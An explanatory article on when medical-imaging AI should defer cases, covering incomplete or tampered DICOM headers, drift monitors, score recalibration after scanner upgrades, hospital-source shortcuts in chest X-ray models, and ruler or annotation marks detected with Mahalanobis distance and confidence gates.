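The body-part field is often empty. Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues (2026), in *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, found it empty in 54% of MRI series and 41% of CT series in a Scottish archive of head scans. It was empty in 59.4% of cases in the hospital archive used for *Building RadiologyNET*. At the university hospital in Erlangen, Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, found it missing in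 24% of image series. The field for left or right was missing in 46% of knee series and 88% of hand series.

Entries that do exist can be inconsistent. The Scottish archive contains "Head&Neck", "head and neck" and "HEAD_NECK". A rule that compares exact text would treat these as three different body parts. The archive's MRI scans have 185,591 different protocol names.

Fields about the equipment and its location may be more complete. In the Scottish archive, the name of the institution was missing in only about 1% of series. Mackenzie and colleagues tabulated software versions for every model in their audit, but they warn that headers were sometimes incomplete and that complete fields can contain errors. None of these studies measured how often the recorded software version is wrong, which is the error rate a version rule depends on.

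A hospital also has to decide what to do when a field is empty. If it defers those cases, a rule on the body part would withhold about half the MRI series in the Scottish archive. If it accepts them, the rule does not check them. Missing entries may also be more common on some manufacturers' scanners. *Anatomy-Weighted CTDIvol from Routine CT Metadata* reports that how often archived CT headers included a radiation dose value differed markedly by manufacturer. A rule that deferred every incomplete header could therefore send more of the patients scanned on one manufacturer's machines to the slower human route, for reasons unrelated to their images.

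Machines with the same software version can still differ in image processing and dose. Mackenzie and colleagues compared two Siemens Inspiration machines that both ran version VB41A but processed images differently. One screening unit seemed to have had its processing customised. Siemens machines in the audit also ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. Some of these settings are in the header, but each manufacturer stores them in a different place, often as alphanumeric codes without a key.

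Wear and replacement parts may not be recorded in the header. Dam (2017), in *Simple Methods for Scanner Drift Normalization*, used the station name and software version to date equipment changes at four sites that scanned knees by MRI, then added two more suspected changes that showed only in the brightness of the images.

### Tampered headers and synthetic images

Anyone with access to the files can edit a header. *QICOM* (2026), a free research tool, can change, add or delete a field in every file of a series and save the result as a copy. This has legitimate uses, such as correcting a wrong series description. But it could also replace an unvalidated software version in the header with a validated one, and a rule that checks only the header would accept the edited file.

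Checking the header against the image is only a partial defence. The MRI model in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* had more difficulty with subtle edits than with severe corruption, and changing one version number to the next is a very subtle edit. The researchers also corrupted the headers at random, whereas a forger would choose values that fit the image.

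Synthetic images get past a header rule in the same way, because whoever generates the image can attach any header, including one copied from a real scan. A provenance rule therefore protects against accidents, but stopping deliberate fraud requires control over who can send files to the AI, or proof of origin that a sender can't just type in.

### One case or a whole stream

All the triggers described so far apply to one case at a time. In Grampian, no single examination could have revealed the upgrade's effect, because a high score on one mammogram is ordinary. The problem appeared only when the researchers plotted the recall rate by month and by machine. If 200 examinations normally lead to about 22 recalls and the next 200 lead to 60, something has changed, even though nobody can tell which of the 60 women the AI flagged wrongly.

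An alarm about a stream therefore calls for a different response than an abstention does. Staff have to find the cause and then decide whether to pause the AI, change its threshold or carry on. The alarm also comes only after the AI has answered the cases that triggered it.

The same score can serve both purposes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* uses control charts, a tool from manufacturing, to pick out single foreign images, such as a CT slice in the wrong plane, and to monitor a simulated stream of 100 images a day for 60 days.

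The recall rate is the simplest measure to monitor because it doesn't require diagnoses. Kelly and colleagues used it because follow-up results were not yet available, but found that it varied a lot from week to week. Comparing the AI with the human readers makes the rate easier to interpret. In Grampian, the AI's rate tripled while the human rate barely changed, which suggested that the images had changed rather than the women being screened. Plotting each machine separately also helps. The four upgrades in Grampian happened at different times, so a single chart for the whole service would have shown a gradual rise.

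### What drift monitors detect and miss

A drift monitor compares a recent batch of cases with one from a reference period. It reduces each image to a list of numbers, which may be features of the image or the model's own outputs, then calculates how far apart the two batches are on average. To check whether that distance could be due to chance, it shuffles all the cases into two random batches, measures the distance again and repeats this hundreds of times. If the random batches are almost never as far apart as the real ones, the monitor raises an alarm.

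*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and during the first wave of COVID-19. A monitor that combined image features with model outputs detected the arrival of the new disease, though with a delay. The model's average AUROC hardly changed, so staff who tracked only that average would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists.

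The monitor's sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of change. When the researchers artificially increased the share of male patients, batches of 500 X-rays never triggered an alarm. Batches of 4,000, which a small hospital may take months to collect, triggered one only when the increase reached 40%. At that batch size, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but the increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%.

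An alarm doesn't prove that the AI is making more mistakes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur, noise and rotation, to chest X-rays and ran two classifiers on them. A monitor on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and a monitor on their outputs in 52%. In six more tests, they altered the features without changing any output, so a hospital would have gained nothing by suspending its AI. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

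The researchers also tested the opposite case by adding a constant to the model's raw outputs, which shifts its probabilities without changing the ranking for any disease. This resembles the doubling of scores in the mammography example. In two further networks, the output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts and the feature monitor detected none. But in the original two classifiers, which had fallen short of the researchers' standard for accuracy, the feature monitor detected more of these shifts than the output monitor did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the monitors measure different things than that either is better.

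Monitoring a model's outputs looks promising for detecting a change of scanner. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested an AI that checks feeding tubes on X-rays for drift in its outputs after sudden changes in equipment, patient age and hospital department. The model was most sensitive to a change of equipment manufacturer. Its AUROC also fell in this study, so an alarm would have been justified.

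### When to recalibrate instead

If an upgrade has shifted the scores but left their ranking intact, abstaining discards useful answers. A new threshold is enough, as it was in Grampian, but the usual way of finding one requires known cancers. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, avoid that requirement by aligning the scores automatically. Several of them worked for Mia's developer.

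The method extends percentile matching from a single cut-off to the whole scale. It ranks a set of scores from the reference scanner and a set from the new one, then replaces each new score with the reference score at the same percentile, so the old threshold applies again. If a score of 50 is higher than 90% of the scores from the upgraded machine, and 25 was higher than 90% of the reference scores, then 50 becomes 25.

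On mammograms from an IMS Giotto machine, a make not in the reference data, alignment raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE machines, the index stayed about the same, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for alignment. After a software upgrade, simulated by sharpening the images, the method recovered quickly using the scores from the previous two weeks.

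A version rule could cover those two weeks. When the software version changes, the hospital could defer that machine's cases while the AI scores them in the background, then resume using the AI with aligned scores. At 250 to 500 examinations per machine, the four upgrades in Grampian would have meant 1,000 to 2,000 deferred examinations instead of 10,256. Nobody has tested this combination on the Grampian data, and a real upgrade may change more than sharpness.

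Alignment assumes that about the same share of patients have the disease as before. If a machine moves to a clinic for women with symptoms, many of its high scores will be correct, and alignment will lower them to screening levels. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so staff can look for other explanations.

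Alignment can also hide later problems, because it makes the new scores resemble the old ones whatever caused the change, so any drift monitor on the outputs has to use the scores from before alignment. If the ranking has deteriorated, the hospital needs a retrained model, and until it has one, deferring that machine's cases is safer.

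## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

In St. Gallen and Grampian, a scanner's make or software shifted the AI's scores. A model can also treat the origin of an image as evidence of disease. If one hospital in the training data has far more pneumonia than another, a network can reduce its errors by learning to tell the hospitals apart. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut. It predicts the diagnosis in the training data, but it isn't a sign of the disease and may not predict the diagnosis elsewhere.

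### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling there was also more liberal, counting pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

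The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on new patients. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pneumonia.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

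The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The extra performance came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. In Indiana, where that ranking was useless, its AUROC was 0.815. This was still the highest of the three Indiana results, so pooling the data did no visible harm there, but the internal test greatly overstated how well the network would perform elsewhere.

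Another network, trained only to identify an image's source, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One strong cue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left or right. Covering the marker wouldn't have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

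To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, the researchers drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The hospitals were presumably just as easy to tell apart in the balanced cohort, but knowing the hospital no longer helped to predict pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

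Shortcuts can also form inside one hospital. A network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the scanner difference only when they looked through the images themselves.

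### A score based on the hospital alone

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 34% of the patients at A and 1% of those at B have pneumonia. A model scores each X-ray by hospital alone, giving every X-ray from A a pneumonia probability of 0.34 and every X-ray from B 0.01.

To find the pooled AUROC, pair each of the 350 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,650 who don't. This makes 577,500 pairs:

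- In 336,600 pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B. The score ranks them correctly.
- In 234,300 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital. The scores tie, and a tie counts as half.
- In 6,600 pairs, the sick patient is from B and the healthy one from A. The score ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is (336,600 + 117,150) / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. When Zech and colleagues ranked their real test images by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861. This is higher than in the invented example because NIH supplied most of the X-rays without pneumonia, which made pairs of the first kind more common.

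### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They assembled a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital.

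Models trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish dataset also did much worse on the first, so taking all the images from one region was not enough to prevent shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

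The team then swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

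These errors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Confidence, distance and a list of hospitals

An output trigger makes the two-hospital score look excellent, even though the score contains no information about the lungs. Chow's rule with the earlier cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 defers all 1,000 X-rays from A and calls all 1,000 from B healthy, which gives 50% coverage and a selective risk of 1%. All 10 pneumonia cases at B are silent failures, each called healthy with 99% confidence.

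Hospital C then starts using the AI. The hospital's images look like B's, but 20% of its patients have pneumonia. The AI calls every X-ray from C healthy with 99% confidence, so it is wrong on 200 of every 1,000. It is confident because the cue is clear. If the cue perfectly predicts the diagnosis in the training data, as in the COVID-19 datasets, the AI's probabilities move close to 0 or 1 and an output trigger defers almost no cases.

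Feature distance can't help at A or B, because both supplied training images. At C, the result depends on how far the features of its images are from those of the training images. In Zech and colleagues' data, the features of Mount Sinai images were largely separate from those of NIH and Indiana images. For a model trained at NIH, feature distance might therefore have flagged Mount Sinai, where performance fell significantly, and accepted Indiana, where it didn't. For a model trained at Mount Sinai, it might have flagged both NIH and Indiana, although performance fell significantly only at NIH. Nobody tested feature distance as a trigger for abstaining on these images.

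A provenance rule that accepts only hospitals where staff have validated the AI will stop every case from hospital C, whatever the images look like. A local test then gives an AUROC of 0.5, so hospital C never switches the AI on. But the rule would also have deferred all 3,807 Indiana X-rays, even though the two models trained at a single hospital showed no significant loss in performance there. As with the cancers in St. Gallen, a local test has to wait for enough positive cases. With the 39 in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the jointly trained model's AUROC ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

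A model may pass a local test without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that, at new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-rays took through the body. A model that uses either as a shortcut could therefore pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A validation team can check for this by calculating the AUROC separately for patients without a tube.

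Checking the list of validated hospitals also won't reveal when a shortcut changes at a hospital already on it. If technicians there switch to a different style of marker, the hospital's name and the scanner's software version stay the same.

### Heatmaps as a warning

Many of these shortcuts lie outside the lungs, so a hospital could defer any case where a heatmap of the regions that influenced the model highlights the corner of the picture. A version of this idea helped little when Chapagai and colleagues tested it on two models trained at NIH, using X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this number to an error detector based on the model's confidence. This raised the detector's AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital.

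For one model, the relationship between heatmap focus and correctness reversed. At NIH, findings with chest-focused heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were more often correct. Adding the heatmaps to a detector fitted at NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi. Confidence worked better than the heatmaps, though not by much. Of the findings this model marked as present in Hanoi, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margin above the decision threshold reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most chest-focused heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%.

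Heatmaps are more useful for auditing a whole model. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find candidate shortcuts, then edited images to confirm them. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

### When the patients change at a known hospital

Suppose hospital B opens an emergency department and its pneumonia rate rises from 1% to 20%, while the scanner, its software and the markers stay the same. The two-hospital score still gives every patient there a probability of 0.01, so the AI now misses 200 pneumonia cases per 1,000 patients instead of 10. An output trigger doesn't fire at that probability, and a drift monitor on the outputs has no change to detect. Input checks may also miss the problem, because feature distance may be as small as before and B is on the list of validated hospitals.

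An audit against outcomes would reveal the change. Staff could take a random sample of 100 X-rays that the AI labelled healthy and check each label against a radiologist's reading or the patient's later diagnosis. They would expect to find about 1 case of pneumonia before the change and about 20 after it. The audit can't help patients the AI has already missed, unless they are diagnosed in time for treatment, but it can show the hospital that it has to stop relying on the model.

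Real changes rarely have one clear cause. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, applied an existing model to 5,893 more recent patients, and its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. They examined the time period, immunization and severity of disease as possible influences. The drop could plausibly come from a changed mix of patients or from changes in the disease itself.

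### Whether current models still encode the source

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a neural network identified almost perfectly which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) ran similar tests with several types of network and found that carefully curated collections were also distinguishable.

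Foundation models, which developers train once on large image collections and then reuse for many tasks, carry the same information. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 public ones. The models' features identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. They identified which of 37 institutions the X-ray came from with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for guessing. Two radiologists also judged which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. No model's distances between X-rays matched their choices significantly better than chance, which is a reason for caution about using such distances as an input trigger.

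A model can encode the source without using it for a diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component that focused on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, and this behaviour persisted after retraining on X-rays. When they disabled the component in a diagnostic model, only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and images where it had focused on the corner were no more affected than the rest. They suspect that other components carry the same information. The text may also have had little influence on the diagnoses. The component was already present in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so it may just respond to high contrast.

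Some recent models have performed well at new hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues' two models had average AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.844 at NIH and 0.824 and 0.803 at Stanford for the same findings. Their AUROCs were higher in Hanoi than at NIH, probably because the labels were cleaner. Both models were trained on data from one hospital, so they could not learn to use differences between hospitals as a shortcut. Their thresholds still transferred badly, as the missed cases of lung edema at Stanford showed.

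COVID-19 detection can also transfer to data from other sources. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the source of the training data, and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets, which had different patients and makes of scanner. At one fixed threshold, sensitivity was between 45% and 52% on all four test sets, so the model missed about half of the cases in each.

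The choice of training data probably explains much of the difference from the earlier COVID-19 models. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and Janizek advised in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021) that every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative cases. Similar rates of disease at each hospital would also help, since the gap Zech and colleagues found appeared even though both hospitals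 had supplied positive and negative cases.

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, may pick up a hospital's reporting style as well as its imaging style. Their results can differ greatly between hospitals. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested two of these models, CheXagent and MedGemma. On X-rays from Boston, CheXagent missed between 8% and 44% of positive cases, depending on the finding. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it missed every positive case for five of the six findings and 89% for the sixth. MedGemma reported no finding as present in any of its 21,862 judgments on the Spanish images.

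The audit doesn't establish that source cues caused these failures, because the findings were also about ten times as common in the Boston data, and the Spanish data had very few positive cases for some of them. But a hospital can defer without knowing the cause. A local test with a few dozen positive cases would have been enough to keep either model out of use there.

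## Rulers and annotations in skin and breast images

The left-right markers on chest X-rays misled models that had learned to rely on them in training. Marks such as a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion or text typed over an ultrasound image can also mislead a model that was trained without them. Checking the scanner against a validated list won't catch these images, because a mark can appear on a single image from any machine. The remaining options are feature distance and the output triggers, which Anthony and Kamnitsas compared.

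### Marked images and their edited copies

They sorted two public collections by hand into images with and without a mark. One contains pictures of skin lesions, which the model classifies as nevi (ordinary moles) or something else. The other contains breast ultrasound images, which the model classifies as normal, benign or malignant.

| | Without a mark | With a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1,403 | 250 (ruler) |
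| Breast ultrasound | 552 | 228 (annotations) |

Anthony and Kamnitsas trained neural networks on 90% of the unmarked images. They kept the other 10% as familiar test images and treated all the marked images as foreign ones. They used two standard network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, and averaged the results over five training runs.

They also made an edited copy of each of the 478 marked images, covering the mark with pixels from elsewhere in the same picture and smoothing the edges. They avoided image generators, which might have added a foreign feature or changed the correct diagnosis. If the model's diagnosis differs between the original and the copy, the mark is the likely cause.

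The skin images are a cleaner test than the breast images. Nevi make up 59% of the skin lesions both with and without a ruler. But 74% of the annotated breast images show a benign abnormality, compared with 49% of the unannotated ones, and 3% are normal, compared with 23%. People presumably annotate an ultrasound image when they have found something on it. The annotated images therefore differ from the training data in content as well as added text.

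### Highest class probability and Mahalanobis distance

The last layer of a classifier gives each class y a raw output f_y. The softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities, and the output trigger uses the largest one:

highest class probability = max over y of exp(f_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

With two classes and raw outputs of 2 and 0, it is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88.

Mahalanobis distance uses an earlier layer. Each feature in that layer is a grid of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. Averaging over the grid gives one number per feature, and together these numbers form a vector z. Developers calculate the mean μ_y of these vectors for the training images of each class, and the covariance matrix Σ_y, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new image from class y is

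d_y² = (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (z − μ_y)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, so a higher score means a more familiar image.

Suppose a skin model has only two features, the darkness of the lesion and the amount of straight lines in the picture. Nevi average (4, 2) and other lesions average (10, 2). In both classes darkness has a variance of 9, lines have a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The matrix calculation then reduces to squaring each difference and dividing it by that feature's variance.

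A typical nevus beside a ruler might have the features (4, 6). It matches the average nevus in darkness but differs by 4 in lines, so its squared distance from the nevi is 0²/9 + 4²/1 = 16. Its squared distance from the other lesions is 6²/9 + 4²/1 = 20. The nevi are the nearest class, so the score is −16.

If the features follow bell curves and the two classes are equally common, the same distances also give the probability of a nevus. It is 1 / (1 + exp(−D/2)), where D is the squared distance to the other lesions minus the squared distance to the nevi.

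| Image | Features | Squared distance to nevi | Squared distance to other lesions | Probability of nevus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nevus | (4, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Lesion halfway between the classes | (7, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Typical nevus beside a ruler | (4, 6) | 16 | 20 | 0.88 |

The ruler adds 16 to both distances, so the difference between them stays at 4 and the probability stays at 0.88. Only the distance score flags this image. The lesion halfway between the two classes is close enough to both to pass the distance check, but the probability flags it because the model can't distinguish which class it belongs to.

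### Which score found the marks and which found the errors

Anthony and Kamnitsas calculated two AUROCs for each score, one for separating unmarked images from marked ones and one for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| | Highest class probability: finding marks | Highest class probability: finding errors | Mahalanobis: finding marks | Mahalanobis: finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.769 | 0.621 |
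| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

Highest class probability was no better than chance at finding rulers and barely better at finding annotations. Mahalanobis distance was much better at both. Highest class probability was better at finding errors, though still not good, and its lead varied. On breast images, Mahalanobis distance was close to useless for finding errors. On skin images with ResNet18, it trailed by only 0.019, which is too little to support a general rule.

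The study covered 16 scores, 12 based on the output and four on features. Monte Carlo dropout and groups of networks, which take much more computing time, changed the AUROCs by at most about 0.02. This agrees with *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, in which Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none consistently beat a simple softmax score at finding errors.

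DICE, an output score computed after dropping the last layer's less important connections, came close to working for both rulers and errors. On skin images with ResNet18, its AUROC was 0.685 for rulers and 0.678 for errors, which was better than Mahalanobis distance for errors and not much worse for rulers. But Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned its settings on foreign images, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

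Mahalanobis distance also benefited from prior knowledge. It was calculated on an early layer because previous work had shown that such layers are best for detecting rulers. A hospital that doesn't know what kind of mark to expect can't choose the layer this way.

### Why a foreign mark can raise confidence

Abstaining on uncertain outputs can catch an unfamiliar image only if the image makes the model less certain. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that a ruler can instead make the model more certain, with a prediction as confident as those on familiar images. In one example the ruler changed the model's prediction from wrong to right, and in another from right to wrong.

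They suggest that the mark may resemble a pattern the network learned to associate with a diagnosis. For example, if dark streaks in the training images usually meant something other than a nevus, the dark lines of a ruler could activate the same features and count as evidence against a nevus. The network has no separate way to record that these lines are outside the lesion and unrelated to the skin.

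Their second explanation is a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built with ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
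2. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Once α is large enough, the input stays in a single region forever.
3. Within that region, the gap between the largest raw output and the others grows in proportion to α, provided that no two classes have identical linear functions there.

With two classes, a logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. As α grows, the input moves further from the training data but the confidence approaches 1, so no threshold on the highest class probability will reject such an input.

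Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so α can't grow without limit. A ruler in a photograph stays within the permitted range. The theorem proves that an ordinary ReLU network has no built-in tendency to become uncertain far from its training data, but it doesn't explain why a particular ruler raises confidence. The ruler's resemblance to a learned pattern is the more plausible explanation.

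Radial basis function networks can avoid the problem because their outputs fade with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training and penalizing confident answers on them. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability overtakes those of the original classes far from the training data. These methods all change how the developer builds or trains the model, so a hospital can't add them to a product it has already bought.

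### Why an unusual image is often easy to diagnose

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image is, but unusual images aren't necessarily difficult to classify. A very large, dark melanoma may lie far from the average melanoma and still be easy to recognise, while dermatologists may disagree about a small lesion of ordinary colour that lies near the average. The score also uses only the distance to the nearest class, but a case like the halfway lesion is ambiguous because the second-nearest class is also close.

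Anthony and Kamnitsas found that distance was a poor guide to accuracy whichever layer they used, so the problem is not limited to early layers, which respond to simple things like edges and textures.

In these experiments, discarding the predictions with the lowest Mahalanobis scores could leave a set that was less accurate than the original, for unmarked as well as marked images. A hospital that relied on Mahalanobis distance alone could therefore hand over many cases and have a higher error rate among the rest.

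### Right only because of the mark

The edited copies also show whether a correct answer depends on the mark. Some answers are right only when the mark is there, and ordinary failure detection counts these as successes along with the answers that are right either way.

Anthony and Kamnitsas applied a threshold on the highest class probability to the VGG16 models. Accuracy improved, but the proportion of marked images hardly fell. Of the marked images that passed, a larger share than before thresholding were classified correctly only because of the mark. The output trigger tended to keep predictions that the mark had shifted towards the correct class. These predictions also raise the AUROC for finding errors, because they are correct and have high confidence.

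As with the hospital shortcuts, the link between the mark and the diagnosis may not hold at another clinic, and the change wouldn't show in the model's confidence.

In the skin collection, the share of nevi was the same with and without rulers. The rulers therefore gave no real information, and any correct answer that depended on one was correct by accident. In a single case, such an answer is still useful to the patient, and deferring it only causes delay. But a hospital that sees good accuracy on images with rulers may conclude that the model can cope with rulers, and use it on many more of them.

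### Two gates in sequence

Because each score misses cases that the other catches, Anthony and Kamnitsas used both. They first removed predictions with a low Mahalanobis score, then those whose highest class probability was low. Li, Sha and colleagues' two-threshold rule has the same structure. In the skin example, rejecting images with a squared distance above 9 would remove the nevus beside a ruler, and rejecting those with a highest class probability below 0.8 would remove the halfway lesion. The typical nevus would pass both checks.

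On the test images, predictions that passed both gates were more accurate, and fewer of them were influenced by a mark. Neither gate alone produced both improvements. The same cases pass whichever gate comes first, as long as the thresholds are fixed in advance. The order affects only which reason the system gives for stopping a case that fails both.

This also meant deferring more cases, possibly a great many. Anthony and Kamnitsas set each threshold at the 75th percentile of the scores on held-out unmarked images and removed everything below it. Taken literally, this means each gate keeps only the top-scoring 25% of ordinary images. Both together would keep at most 25%, and about 6% if the two scores were unrelated. But researchers in this field often name a threshold after the share of familiar images it keeps. If Anthony and Kamnitsas did so, each gate keeps 75%, and the pair keeps between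 50% and 75%.

Even on the more generous reading, the system would hand over at least a quarter of the ordinary images, and perhaps half. The experiment is good evidence that the two gates remove different problems, but few clinics would want to use these thresholds. If each gate were set to keep 95% of ordinary images, the two together would keep at least 90%, but more marked images and more errors would get through.

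### What it costs to catch nearly every mark

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test for foreign images on the same two collections. Mahalanobis distance again did better than highest class probability, but by a smaller margin. Its AUROC was 0.727 against 0.615 for rulers and 0.608 against 0.543 for annotations. Its lead on skin images was 0.112, down from 0.276 with ResNet18 in the original study.

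They also proposed a better detector, which trains a new network for each incoming image to separate that image from the model's training images. A foreign image has something that sets it apart, so the network learns to separate it quickly, while a familiar image takes longer. The number of training rounds is the score. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's parameters, so neither has to send images to the other.

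This raised the AUROC to 0.880 for rulers and 0.666 for annotations. But catching nearly every mark would still have been expensive:

| Score | Ordinary skin images flagged when the rule catches 95% of rulers | Ordinary breast images flagged when the rule catches 95% of annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61% | 73% |
| New network for each image | 40% | 68% |

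The new method also takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image. That may be acceptable for a skin lesion that a doctor will review the next day, but not during a live ultrasound. Wagner and colleagues did not test whether the method finds wrong answers, so it is a candidate for the first gate only.

### Foreign objects and diseases that distance misses

Mahalanobis distance isn't always the best method for detecting images unlike the training data. Wagner and colleagues also showed chest X-rays with pacemakers to a model trained to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays without any such devices. The AUROC for detecting the pacemaker images was 0.634 with highest class probability, 0.555 with Mahalanobis distance, and 0.839 with their new method.

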